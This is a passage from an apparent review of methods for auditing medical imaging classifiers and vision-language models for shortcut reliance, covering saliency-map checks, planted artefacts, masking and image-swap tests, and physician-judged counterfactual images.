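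*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's result depends on the task. Guided Backprop also passed when the images contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ran a version of the check on newer networks, randomising ten layers at a time, and the maps from all five of their methods changed moderately or strongly. Passing is weak evidence in any case, because a map can depend on the model's parameters and still fail to show what the model relies on.

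### The right place and the wrong feature

Saliency maps mark locations in an image, but an auditor wants to know which features the model used. If a network diagnoses a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it, the map may well be centred on the affected side of the chest, where a radiologist would expect it. Image contrast, another known shortcut, has no specific location for a map to mark.

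*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) describes two skin-lesion models with the same AUROC of 0.85. Saliency maps for one model highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, and its developers concluded that those predictions should be ignored. They did not conclude that a prediction could be trusted when its map centred on the lesion, because such a map didn't show that the model had learned anything clinically meaningful there.

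Researchers nonetheless often grade maps by their overlap with an expert's outline of the disease. Cedro and Chlebus used this overlap to test whether larger models give better explanations. They took 11 networks with 7 to 303 million parameters, trained or fine-tuned each on two collections of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs, and computed maps with five methods. For each image, they selected as many top-scoring pixels as the outline contained and calculated the share that fell inside it. Another measure took negative scores into account. The largest model did best in 11 of the 90 tests for an effect of model size. Smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference.

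On X-rays of collapsed lungs, the networks had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.87, yet only 1% to 3% of the selected pixels fell inside the expert outlines. Those outlines cover 1.4% of the average image, so a random selection of pixels would have overlapped with them about as much. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues elsewhere in the image, though they add that such small outlines make high overlap hard to achieve. It's also possible that the networks did use the collapsed lung and the maps failed to show it, and the overlap can't tell us whether the model or the map is at fault.

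### Planted shortcuts

To separate them, researchers need a model whose evidence they already know, and the easiest way to get one is to plant a shortcut in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag only if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty class, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10%. Other versions of the experiment used knee X-rays or dog photographs, with a striped pattern or a blurred background as the shortcut.

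An auditor who knows about the tag and looks at tagged images can see it in the maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, maps from the bone-age networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. But maps from clean networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. On images without the tag, which may be all an unsuspecting auditor has, the maps did not clearly reveal the problem. No method reliably exposed the blur, even when the team knew to look for it.

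The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a hint about possible shortcuts, the median answer for a classifier that relied on one was 3 out of 5 with saliency maps and 4 with no explanation. So the maps made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. With a hint, people rejected it only when they had a method that scores concepts named in advance. Similarly, in an earlier experiment in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), the attributions clearly highlighted a planted background, but users still didn't convincingly reject the model.

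Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) got more encouraging results in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction in chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and measured how much of the artefact fell within the highest-scoring 10% of each map. They used only images in which the artefact flipped the prediction. Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artefact. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image, which can cover a small tag but not a long thin line. The best method overall was Attri-Net, a network that first draws a map for each diagnosis and then makes its prediction from that map.

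This scoring requires knowing where the artefact is. It shows that the clue is in the map, not that an unsuspecting reader would notice it. The best evidence on that point comes from a follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), which summarises the model's evidence for each diagnosis in a single image. The planted text "CXR-ROOM1" was plainly legible in the summary for enlarged hearts, so a reader could spot it without already suspecting it. Faint lettering also appeared in the summary for edema, a build-up of fluid, although the team had never attached the tag to that diagnosis. But Attri-Net can explain only its own predictions, not those of a trained network of another design, and an artefact such as a blur would give the reader no text to recognise.

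Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that the maps contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three artefacts in simple images of geometric shapes, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from one map which kind of network had produced it. On networks not used in its training, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on some images without the artefact. This answers the 2022 results only in principle, because training the classifier requires examples of networks with the shortcut in question, and an auditor who had those would already suspect it.

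### Testing attributions on edited X-rays

A pasted tag is also much cruder than the evidence in a real diagnosis. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a way to test attributions on real findings. They used six open vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. The team asked the models yes-or-no questions ("Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?") about chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around the findings, and kept only the correct answers. An image-editing model then removed the finding from inside the box. If the answer flipped, but stayed the same when the edits were outside the box, the team could be fairly sure that the model had needed what was in the box.

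Most correct answers failed this test. About a third passed for the best combination of model and dataset, and about 4% passed for Gemma3-4B, a general-purpose model, on the same dataset. Some of these failures probably occur because the models tend to answer yes. All the questions seem to concern findings that were present, so a model that usually answers yes would score well and rarely change its answer. The two models with medical training had the highest pass rates on two of the three datasets.

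The 3,940 cases that passed served as a test for 11 attribution methods. The score is the area shared by the method's boxes and the expert's, as a percentage of the area covered by either. These are some of the results for models that answered directly, without written reasoning:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
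| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion (cover patches, watch the answer) | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Asking the model for the location | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| MedFocus (the team's own) | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

The high score for gradient-weighted attention is misleading, because the method covered practically all of every expert box only by marking far too much of the image. Integrated gradients scored low partly because of the cut-off used to turn a map into boxes. Tuning the cut-off for each model doubled the method's average score from 13 to 26, still well below MedFocus at 38. Many methods did worse when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

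MedFocus blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the heart or the left lung, and picks the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. It takes its list of regions from ImaGenome, the dataset on which its lead is largest. On VinDr-CXR it barely beats occlusion. Passing the test shows that a model needed the boxed region, but the model may also have used other parts of the image. The filter may also exclude findings that depend on the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. Even in these cases, where the evidence was clearest, the standard methods mostly missed or obscured it.

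### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution methods can accept most of these criticisms, because they only need a map to suggest something worth testing. For example, *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cites a study in which these methods revealed that some COVID-19 detectors relied on confounding factors in the X-rays instead of signs of the disease. Checking test accuracy could easily have failed to reveal this because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test images often share the false cues.

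Adebayo and Muelly's team criticise attribution methods but still recommend them for confirming that a model relies on a suspected visible feature. The auditor computes attributions on images that contain the feature, for the class it is supposed to favour. The team's tests on clean networks show that attributions can highlight a tag even when the model ignores it, so the auditor also needs other evidence.

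The defence is convincing for signals with a definite shape and location. It is weaker for blur, contrast or the mix of patients, which may never produce a suspicious spot on a map, so an auditor who finds none has learned little. A false alarm does little harm because the auditor can test it. If the map highlights the dark corners of a skin photograph, for example, the auditor can crop them out and run the model again.

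## Tests that change the input and watch the prediction

In an intervention, the auditor changes one thing in the input, such as cropping the dark corners out of a skin photograph, leaves the rest alone, and compares the model's predictions before and after. This is the most direct evidence of reliance, because reliance here means how much the prediction changes when only that thing changes. In the toy pneumonia model, painting out the portable-scanner marker on the X-ray of a patient with an opacity lowers the predicted risk from 62.2% to 26.9%. The lungs and the model's parameters are the same in both runs, so only the marker can explain the difference. Tests within strata compare different patients, so they can't rule out other explanations in this way.

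A prediction that stays the same is harder to interpret. Suppose a network reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects either the dark rim of air or the chest drain. If an X-ray shows both, erasing the drain doesn't change the prediction. To expose the shortcut, the auditor has to add a drain to an X-ray of healthy lungs, or erase one from an X-ray taken after the lung has re-expanded.

It is also difficult to change only one thing. Each of the common designs has a side effect that can pass for reliance:

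| What the auditor does | Result that shows reliance | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Masks a region | The prediction changes, but not when an equal mask covers another place | The model reacts to an unnatural grey or black patch |
| Keeps only the region | The model still separates ill from healthy patients | The outline or size of the cut-out gives the label away |
| Swaps in another patient's image | The answer follows the diagnosis of the new patient | The new image also differs in devices, scanner and other diseases |
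| Removes the image and keeps the text | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing | The model refuses, or falls back on a default answer |
| Alters one value in a patient record | The predicted risk changes | The altered record describes a patient who cannot exist |

### Masking the lungs and the optic disc

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) made five versions of each of 93,203 chest X-rays from the public PadChest collection: the full X-ray, two with the lungs blacked out (along their outline or as a rectangle), and two with everything except the lungs blacked out. They trained a set of networks on each version and tested each set on all five.

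The networks could still predict all five conditions when the lungs were removed from the images. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.93 whenever the training and test images had the same mask. Even when the mask covered the whole rectangle around the lungs, the lowest AUROC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the margins of the image held predictive information beyond those three variables. Networks trained on full X-rays also did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, for all five conditions.

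Part of this has a harmless explanation. The heart lies between the lungs, so an enlarged heart stays visible when the lungs are masked along their outline, and some fluid may lie outside that outline too. An X-ray showing only the lungs is also mostly black, so it differs more from the full images a network was trained on than one with only the lungs blacked out. But that difference can't explain why networks trained on images without lungs still did well. A radiology resident who read a sample of the images found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in those without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart, so the networks were using something there that a doctor could not readily see.

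The team repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, with glaucoma as the diagnosis. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by judging how large the central hollow is relative to the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

| Version of the photograph | AUROC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
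| Disc removed along its outline | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc removed | 0.44 |

These results fit a clean model, which works with the disc and performs at chance without it, but they also fit a model that uses the size of the disc. Disc size varies between people and is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the cut-outs for the glaucoma images only, the AUROC of the networks trained on cut-out discs rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there, because those networks were using the size of the hole in the mask. The glaucoma models had looked clean because the shortcut was inside the region that the mask preserved. This may also be why the outlined disc gave better results than the full photograph, since an outline makes the size easy to detect. The size test covered only networks trained on masked images, so we don't know whether networks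 trained on full photographs also use disc size.

### Taking the image away

A vision-language model can also take a shortcut by answering from the text of the question without using the image. The simplest test is to send the text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues did this with quiz cases from two medical journals, each a short case description with images and a list of possible answers. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the New England Journal of Medicine cases, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA cases.

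Many of those cases may be solvable from the text, in which case answering them without the image is not a fault. The team therefore picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 also scored about 37% without it. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it mostly refused to answer, which is arguably the best behaviour when the image is missing.

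The above-chance score without images seems to have come from the answer options. When the team replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20.0%, while its score with images rose to 90.9%. The original wrong options probably gave clues because they were closely related to the right one. Memorisation may also have contributed, since many of these cases are online.

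In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as brittle matching of images to answers. The result can also be read more favorably, because a model that picks the new answer half the time from five options is clearly using the new image, and the replacement images may have been harder.

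*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four later models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, still kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. Asked to diagnose non-existent images, Gemini 3 Pro often named urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma, so a patient whose upload failed might be given such a diagnosis. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average on held-out questions.

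With the image missing, GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said so and told it to guess than when the prompt did not. Auditors often use that kind of prompt to find questions that can be answered without an image, so they probably miss some.

Some of the newest models have learned to point out that an image is missing. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) measured how often models did this on 1,116 non-medical science questions. GPT-6 Astra did so 48.0% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon did so 0.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 3.0%, although the Claude figure counts replies blocked by safety filters as failures.

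Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a reason to expect this behaviour. Training minimises a loss that measures how improbable the model found the right answers. The best model that ignores the image V does worse than the best model that uses it by

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

where A is the answer and Q the question. This is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If 90% of questions of the form "Is there a fracture?" have the answer yes, the uncertainty left after reading the question is 0.47 bits, so ignoring the image can't cost more than that. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing images, so nothing in training penalises an answer to one.

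The size of the gap depends on the questions. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gave small open models a similar-looking wrong image. Scores fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 on general ones. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found image information critical to good answers in real online consultations, but it had selected moments at which the patient's photographs mattered to the doctor's reply, so the results don't conflict.

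Another weakness of removal tests is that the model must still give an answer, and its score can depend on how the image is removed. One model that Zafar and colleagues tested scored 43.5% with a blank grey image and 34.5% with no image at all. An auditor who wants to know whether the answer depends on the finding has to show the model a real X-ray with a different diagnosis.

### The same question about another patient's X-ray

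Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) built an audit around this idea in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They tested eight systems with openly available parameters. Five were vision-language models, and two were language models that received only the question, as controls. The eighth, RAD-DINO, is an image network with a simple classifier on top for each finding, and it received only the image.

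The 2,548 yes-or-no questions came from three sources. In 452, the finding was present and a radiologist had drawn a box around it. Another 1,400 asked about findings that were present in 650 cases and absent in 750. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report, often with an error deliberately added, described the X-ray.

For the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, the team kept the question fixed and swapped the X-ray twice. A same-label swap brings in another patient with the same answer, for example a second patient with pneumonia. An opposite-label swap brings in a patient with the other answer. Among the questions a system got right on the original X-ray, three rates summarise the result:

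- Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) = share of answers that stay the same after the same-label swap
- Opposite-label flip rate (OFR) = share of answers that change after the opposite-label swap
- Swap specificity premium (SSP) = OFR − (100 − UAR)

The bracket in the last formula is the share of answers that change although the correct answer has not. Subtracting it corrects for random answering, which can look like image use. A system that answers at random would flip half its answers after an opposite-label swap, but also half after a same-label swap. A perfect reader would have an SSP of 100, and any system that gives the same answer to every image has an SSP of 0.

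Mistral-Small-4-119B shows why both swaps are necessary. It answered 800 questions correctly on the original X-rays. After the opposite-label swap, 15.0% of those answers changed, so it plainly reacts to the image. But its UAR was 86.4, so 13.6% also changed after the same-label swap:

SSP = 15.0 − (100 − 86.4) = 15.0 − 13.6 = 1.4

The 95% interval (−1.0 to 3.9) includes zero. When the image changed, the model's answers changed about equally often whether or not the finding had changed.

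| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2* |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 |
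| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 |

*Finding-presence questions only. For Gemma the SSP differs slightly from the formula because it uses only questions answered after both swaps.

LLaVA-Med-7B, a model made for medical images, answered yes to every question. The four systems at the top of the table do use the image, but for about half of the questions they had answered correctly, they gave the same answer when the X-ray showed the opposite. All eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about X-rays from another hospital.

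This would not have been apparent from the accuracy column. MedGemma-27B-text, which never received an X-ray, outscored two of the vision-language models. On the 452 questions where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B, because it answered yes to nearly everything. Always answering yes would have scored 100%. On the 1,400 mixed questions, it scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% for always answering no.

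Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on present and absent findings, removes this advantage because any constant answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions that required the X-ray, Gemma scored 63.4% on this measure and the text-only control scored 53.0%, so the image helped by only about ten points.

The team also ran the removal tests, and the results support the case for swapping. When random noise or a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray, the three vision-language models that use the image answered "no" whenever they answered. Their accuracy then depended only on how many questions had "no" as the right answer. Gemma often declined to answer when given the cat photograph, replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

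A positive SSP shows that a system uses something in the image that accompanies the finding, but not necessarily the finding itself. A model that detected chest drains instead of collapsed lungs could also have a positive SSP. When Lotfinia and colleagues restricted the test to swaps that kept the direction of the X-ray beam the same, the systems that used the image still had SSPs of 16 to 34. This rules out beam direction as the explanation, but not chest drains or accompanying diseases.

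### Blacking out the finding

To test more directly whether the models relied on the clinical evidence, the team blacked out the area inside the radiologist's box in the 452 marked cases. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's, 17.5% of Qwen's and 6.3% of RAD-DINO's.

A black rectangle can change a prediction simply because it looks unusual, so they also placed one of equal size elsewhere. It changed 3% to 10% of the three vision-language models' correct answers when placed in the far corner of the image, and 10% to 15% when placed at a matched position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. Subtracting the matched rectangle's effect left an effect for the marked region of about 20 percentage points for Gemma, 18 for MedGemma and 4 each for Qwen and RAD-DINO. Using only the corner rectangle for comparison would have made every system appear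 to rely more on the marked region.

RAD-DINO's answers followed the swapped diagnosis more closely than those of any other system, yet hiding the finding hardly affected them. Either it picks up disease from the whole image or it relies on accompanying signals such as devices, but this experiment doesn't show which. Gemma's answers depended on the box in 72% of cases with the standard view, but in only 21% with the view that hospitals mostly take with portable machines, in sicker patients. This difference could arise because Gemma used signs of severe illness as a substitute, or because the two groups had different mixes of findings.

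Radiologists' answers help show how often hiding part of an image should be expected to change an answer. Two radiologists read 200 cases, half with the finding present, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%. With the box blacked out, one radiologist changed 38.4% of the correct answers on present findings and the other changed 13.3%. The three vision-language models that use the image fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%. So a correct answer that stays the same under the mask doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. The radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the image when the important part was hidden, and many boxes were too small or in the wrong place. Two raters accepted only 58 and 47 of 120 boxes as covering the main location of the finding.

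A comparison with doctors can be badly misleading when every case has the finding, because a model that always reports the finding would get a perfect score. On a smaller set of 80 such cases, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100%, while the three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

### Erasing lesions for the newest models

The systems in that audit were all open models. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested nine leading commercial ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Instead of a black box, an editing program filled in the lesion with plausible tissue. For the control, the same program repainted a patch of identical shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The score is again a difference:

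evidence sensitivity gap = P(denies or refers | lesion erased) − P(denies or refers | control edit)

"Refers" means the model passes the case to a human. A model that reacts only to signs of editing scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They answered 83% to 89% of questions correctly when the lesion was present, but also reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions. Some of these errors are due to the editing, which often left traces of the finding. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images were edited, judged the finding present in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Colonoscopy gives the fairest figure because the physicians' readings there supported the erasures. The commercial models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. A much smaller model that Gurram had trained on such edits reported 1%, so the images contained enough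 information to tell that the polyp was gone.

The prompt can also change the result. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) masked the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model gave one in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt asked it to describe the image first, it declined to give a diagnosis in 72%. An audit should therefore use the prompt the hospital will use.

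### One value in a patient record

With a model built on patient records, the auditor can change a single number exactly, without a patch or an editing program. But clinical values are correlated. Excess lactic acid uses up bicarbonate, a buffer in the blood, so a high lactate usually comes with a low bicarbonate. Raising the lactate alone may create a patient record unlike any in the model's training data.

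A hypothetical model shows what can go wrong. It predicts a 5% risk of death if bicarbonate is 20 mmol/L or more. If bicarbonate is lower, it predicts a 15% risk when lactate is under 4 mmol/L and a 40% risk when lactate is 4 mmol/L or more.

| Lactate | Bicarbonate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 5% |
| 8 | 24 | 5% |
| 1 | 14 | 15% |
| 8 | 14 | 40% |

An auditor who raises only a healthy patient's lactate moves from the first row to the second, finds no change in risk, and wrongly concludes that the model ignores lactate. The same change raises the risk by 25 points in a patient whose bicarbonate is already low. The test can also make lactate seem more important than it is. A more flexible model may behave oddly in the second row, as it may with the impossible patients that SHAP can create, so a large jump there may not show how the model treats real patients.

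Some combinations of input values are impossible. Body-mass index is calculated from height and weight, so an auditor who changes the weight has to recalculate the index. When values are only correlated, the auditor can change them together, for example by raising lactate and lowering bicarbonate as would happen in a patient going into shock. This gives a believable patient, but it tests how much the model relies on the pair rather than on each value separately.

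Another option is to take the new lactate from a real patient with a similar bicarbonate and blood pressure, which is the closest equivalent of swapping X-rays. A closer match makes the altered patient more realistic but leaves less difference between the new lactate and the original. If the other values almost determine the lactate, the test can hardly change it, and the model will seem not to rely on lactate. It makes sense to run both the unrestricted and matched tests. If their results disagree, either the model's response to lactate depends on the other values, or the unrestricted change has produced a combination of values unlike those in the training data.

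Deleting a test result can remove two signals, because the decision to order the test may be informative as well as the result. If the model fills gaps with the median, deleting a lactate of 8 replaces it with a typical lactate. To separate the result from the decision to test, the auditor has to change the number while keeping the test recorded as done. If the model has a separate input for whether the test was done, the auditor can then change that input on its own.

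## Counterfactual images judged by physicians

To make a counterfactual image, an auditor chooses a new prediction, and a generative model alters the original image realistically to produce it. For example, if a classifier labels a mole benign, the generator might darken the mole and add a second colour until the label changes to malignant. Doctors then compare the images and name the differences. These may include signals nobody had suspected, because the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what to change, as they would when masking a lesion or changing a lactate value.

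### Training the generator

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this approach to audit five skin-lesion classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. Nature Biomedical Engineering published the audit in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

Their generator G takes an image x and a target score c, and returns an altered image G(x, c) that should get the score c from the classifier f. The classifier's parameters stay fixed while training adjusts the generator to minimise the average of

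λ₁ × KL(c ‖ f(G(x, c))) + λ₂ × ( |x − G(x, f(x))| + |x − G(G(x, c), f(x))| ) − λ₃ × D(G(x, c))

The first term makes the prediction change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the target score and the score the classifier gives. For a target of 0.95, the divergence is 0.49 if the classifier gives 0.5 and 0.02 if it gives 0.9.

The second term keeps the altered image close to the original. The generator should return an image unchanged when the target is the image's current score, and it should restore the original when given the altered image with the original score as its target. These requirements discourage it from replacing one patient's mole with another's.

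The third term rewards realistic images. D is a discriminator, a network that is trained alongside the generator to tell real images from generated ones, and it gives higher values to images that look real. Without this term, the generator could change the prediction by adding faint noise that no doctor could interpret.

The weights λ control the balance. The technique's original developers set the closeness weight to 100, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3, with the other two at 1, to make the differences visible to people. The auditor therefore partly determines how much an image changes.

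### Five classifiers and two dermatologists

Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), came from smartphone apps. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm is an academic model with a later version approved in Europe. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition. The team trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two collections, one of 20,260 dermoscopic images and one of 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor.

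The generator made two versions of each original image, a "benign" one with a target score of 0.05 and a "malignant" one with a target score of 0.95. Comparing these versions with each other cancels out any change the generator makes to every image, such as a slight blur. An original qualified only if its two versions fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold for all five classifiers and the dermatologists found no obvious artefacts. The audit used 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs that met these conditions, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

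Two dermatologists examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which or which classifier each pair came from. They first chose the image that looked more like melanoma. Then they described each difference in their own words and recorded which image showed more of it. After each had done 100 pairs, the team merged equivalent descriptions into a list of attributes, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one entry. The dermatologists could still add new attributes later.

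A reading is one dermatologist's assessment of one pair of images. An attribute's score was the share of readings in which the dermatologist recorded it in a given direction. The team assigned the attribute a direction only if one direction was more than twice as common as the other. For example, hair would get no direction if dermatologists saw more of it in the malignant version in 30% of readings and more in the benign version in 20%.

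| Attribute | Version that showed more of it | Clinical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Accepted |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Accepted |
| Atypical pigment network | Malignant, for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Accepted |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Accepted |
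| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Debatable, may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in photographs | Doubtful, may reveal the location on the body |
| Pinker skin across the image | Depends on the classifier | Almost certainly undesirable, probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant in photographs | Worrying, may reflect skin tone or lighting |

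For every classifier, a darker lesion was the most common difference between the paired images, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The classifiers differed more in how they responded to the surrounding skin. For example, a pinker image lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score but raised Scanoma's. ModelDerm gave darker lesions lower scores on dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on, and it agreed with the dermatologists on those images less often than chance. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with dermatologists about these pairs is a poor guide to accuracy.

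In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggests that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair sometimes raised the score in photographs. In dermoscopic images, however, hair usually lowered the score.

### Terms a clinician can dispute

The team also tried three kinds of saliency map, but learned little from them except that the classifier may focus on the lesion. From the counterfactual images, they could make statements such as "pinker images get lower melanoma scores", which a dermatologist can reject as an effect of lighting without knowing anything about neural networks.

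Clinicians can also defend a signal that at first looks spurious. In a 2023 preprint, the team found no literature showing that dermatologists commonly use any of the background attributes, including brown spots, as signs. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) made an exception for brown spots, citing evidence that sun-damaged skin surrounds melanomas more often than benign moles. This evidence strengthened the case for accepting the signal, although the classifiers had not changed.

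The images can also help in judging individual errors. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network, and the team's dermatologists said they would have biopsied it for the same reason. Another false alarm arose partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like pattern, a much less defensible reason.

### Checking a named attribute directly

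Once a doctor has named an attribute, an auditor can sometimes change it without the generator. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount and ran the classifiers again. A pink tint changed the classifiers' scores in the directions the dermatologists had recorded. The largest average change from any colour shift was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. Because the test needs neither the generator nor the doctors, it is strong evidence that the classifiers rely on colour balance.

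The same approach failed for dark skin because the results depended on which of three methods DeGrave used to adjust the brightness of the photographs. It is therefore unclear whether classifiers such as SIIM-ISIC respond to skin tone itself or to dim lighting. Either could harm patients with dark skin, since camera makers often tune exposure and colour for light skin. For most of the other attributes, such as pigment networks, the team could not reliably change one without disturbing others, so those findings rest on the counterfactual images alone.

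### What the generator adds and the doctors miss

A generator can change image features that the classifier ignores. The closeness term allows an irrelevant change if the generator can undo it, and in the original version of the technique the discriminator encouraged such changes. It compared each generated image with real images that had received the same score, so the training rewarded the generator for copying any feature common among them.

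DeGrave and colleagues demonstrated this with a red dot. They trained a classifier on images without dots, then trained generators on a set in which every melanoma image had a dot in the corner. The original technique changed the dot along with the prediction, which would have led an auditor to blame the classifier for a shortcut it didn't use. When the team had the discriminator compare generated images with all real images, the generator no longer changed the dot.

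The red dot is an easy case because an image looks equally real with or without it. If two attributes almost always occur together in real skin, an image with only one may look fake, so the realism term could make the generator change both. The audit also can't show whether one attribute matters only when another is present.

Generators can also miss attributes that a classifier uses. DeGrave notes that networks of this type have difficulty with large changes of shape, so they may rarely alter the size of a lesion even if the classifier relies on it. If an attribute does not appear in the results, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier does not use it.

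The method is also limited to what doctors can notice and describe. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, which is difficult for ophthalmologists, so a classifier may well use patterns for which doctors have no name. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. An attribute's frequency also depends on how noticeable the attribute is, so it doesn't measure how strongly the classifier relies on it. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar method at Google, in which an interdisciplinary panel interprets the images. People from other fields may recognise a camera artefact that a dermatologist would overlook, but the panel can still miss patterns that none of its members notice.

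### More realism, or no generator at all

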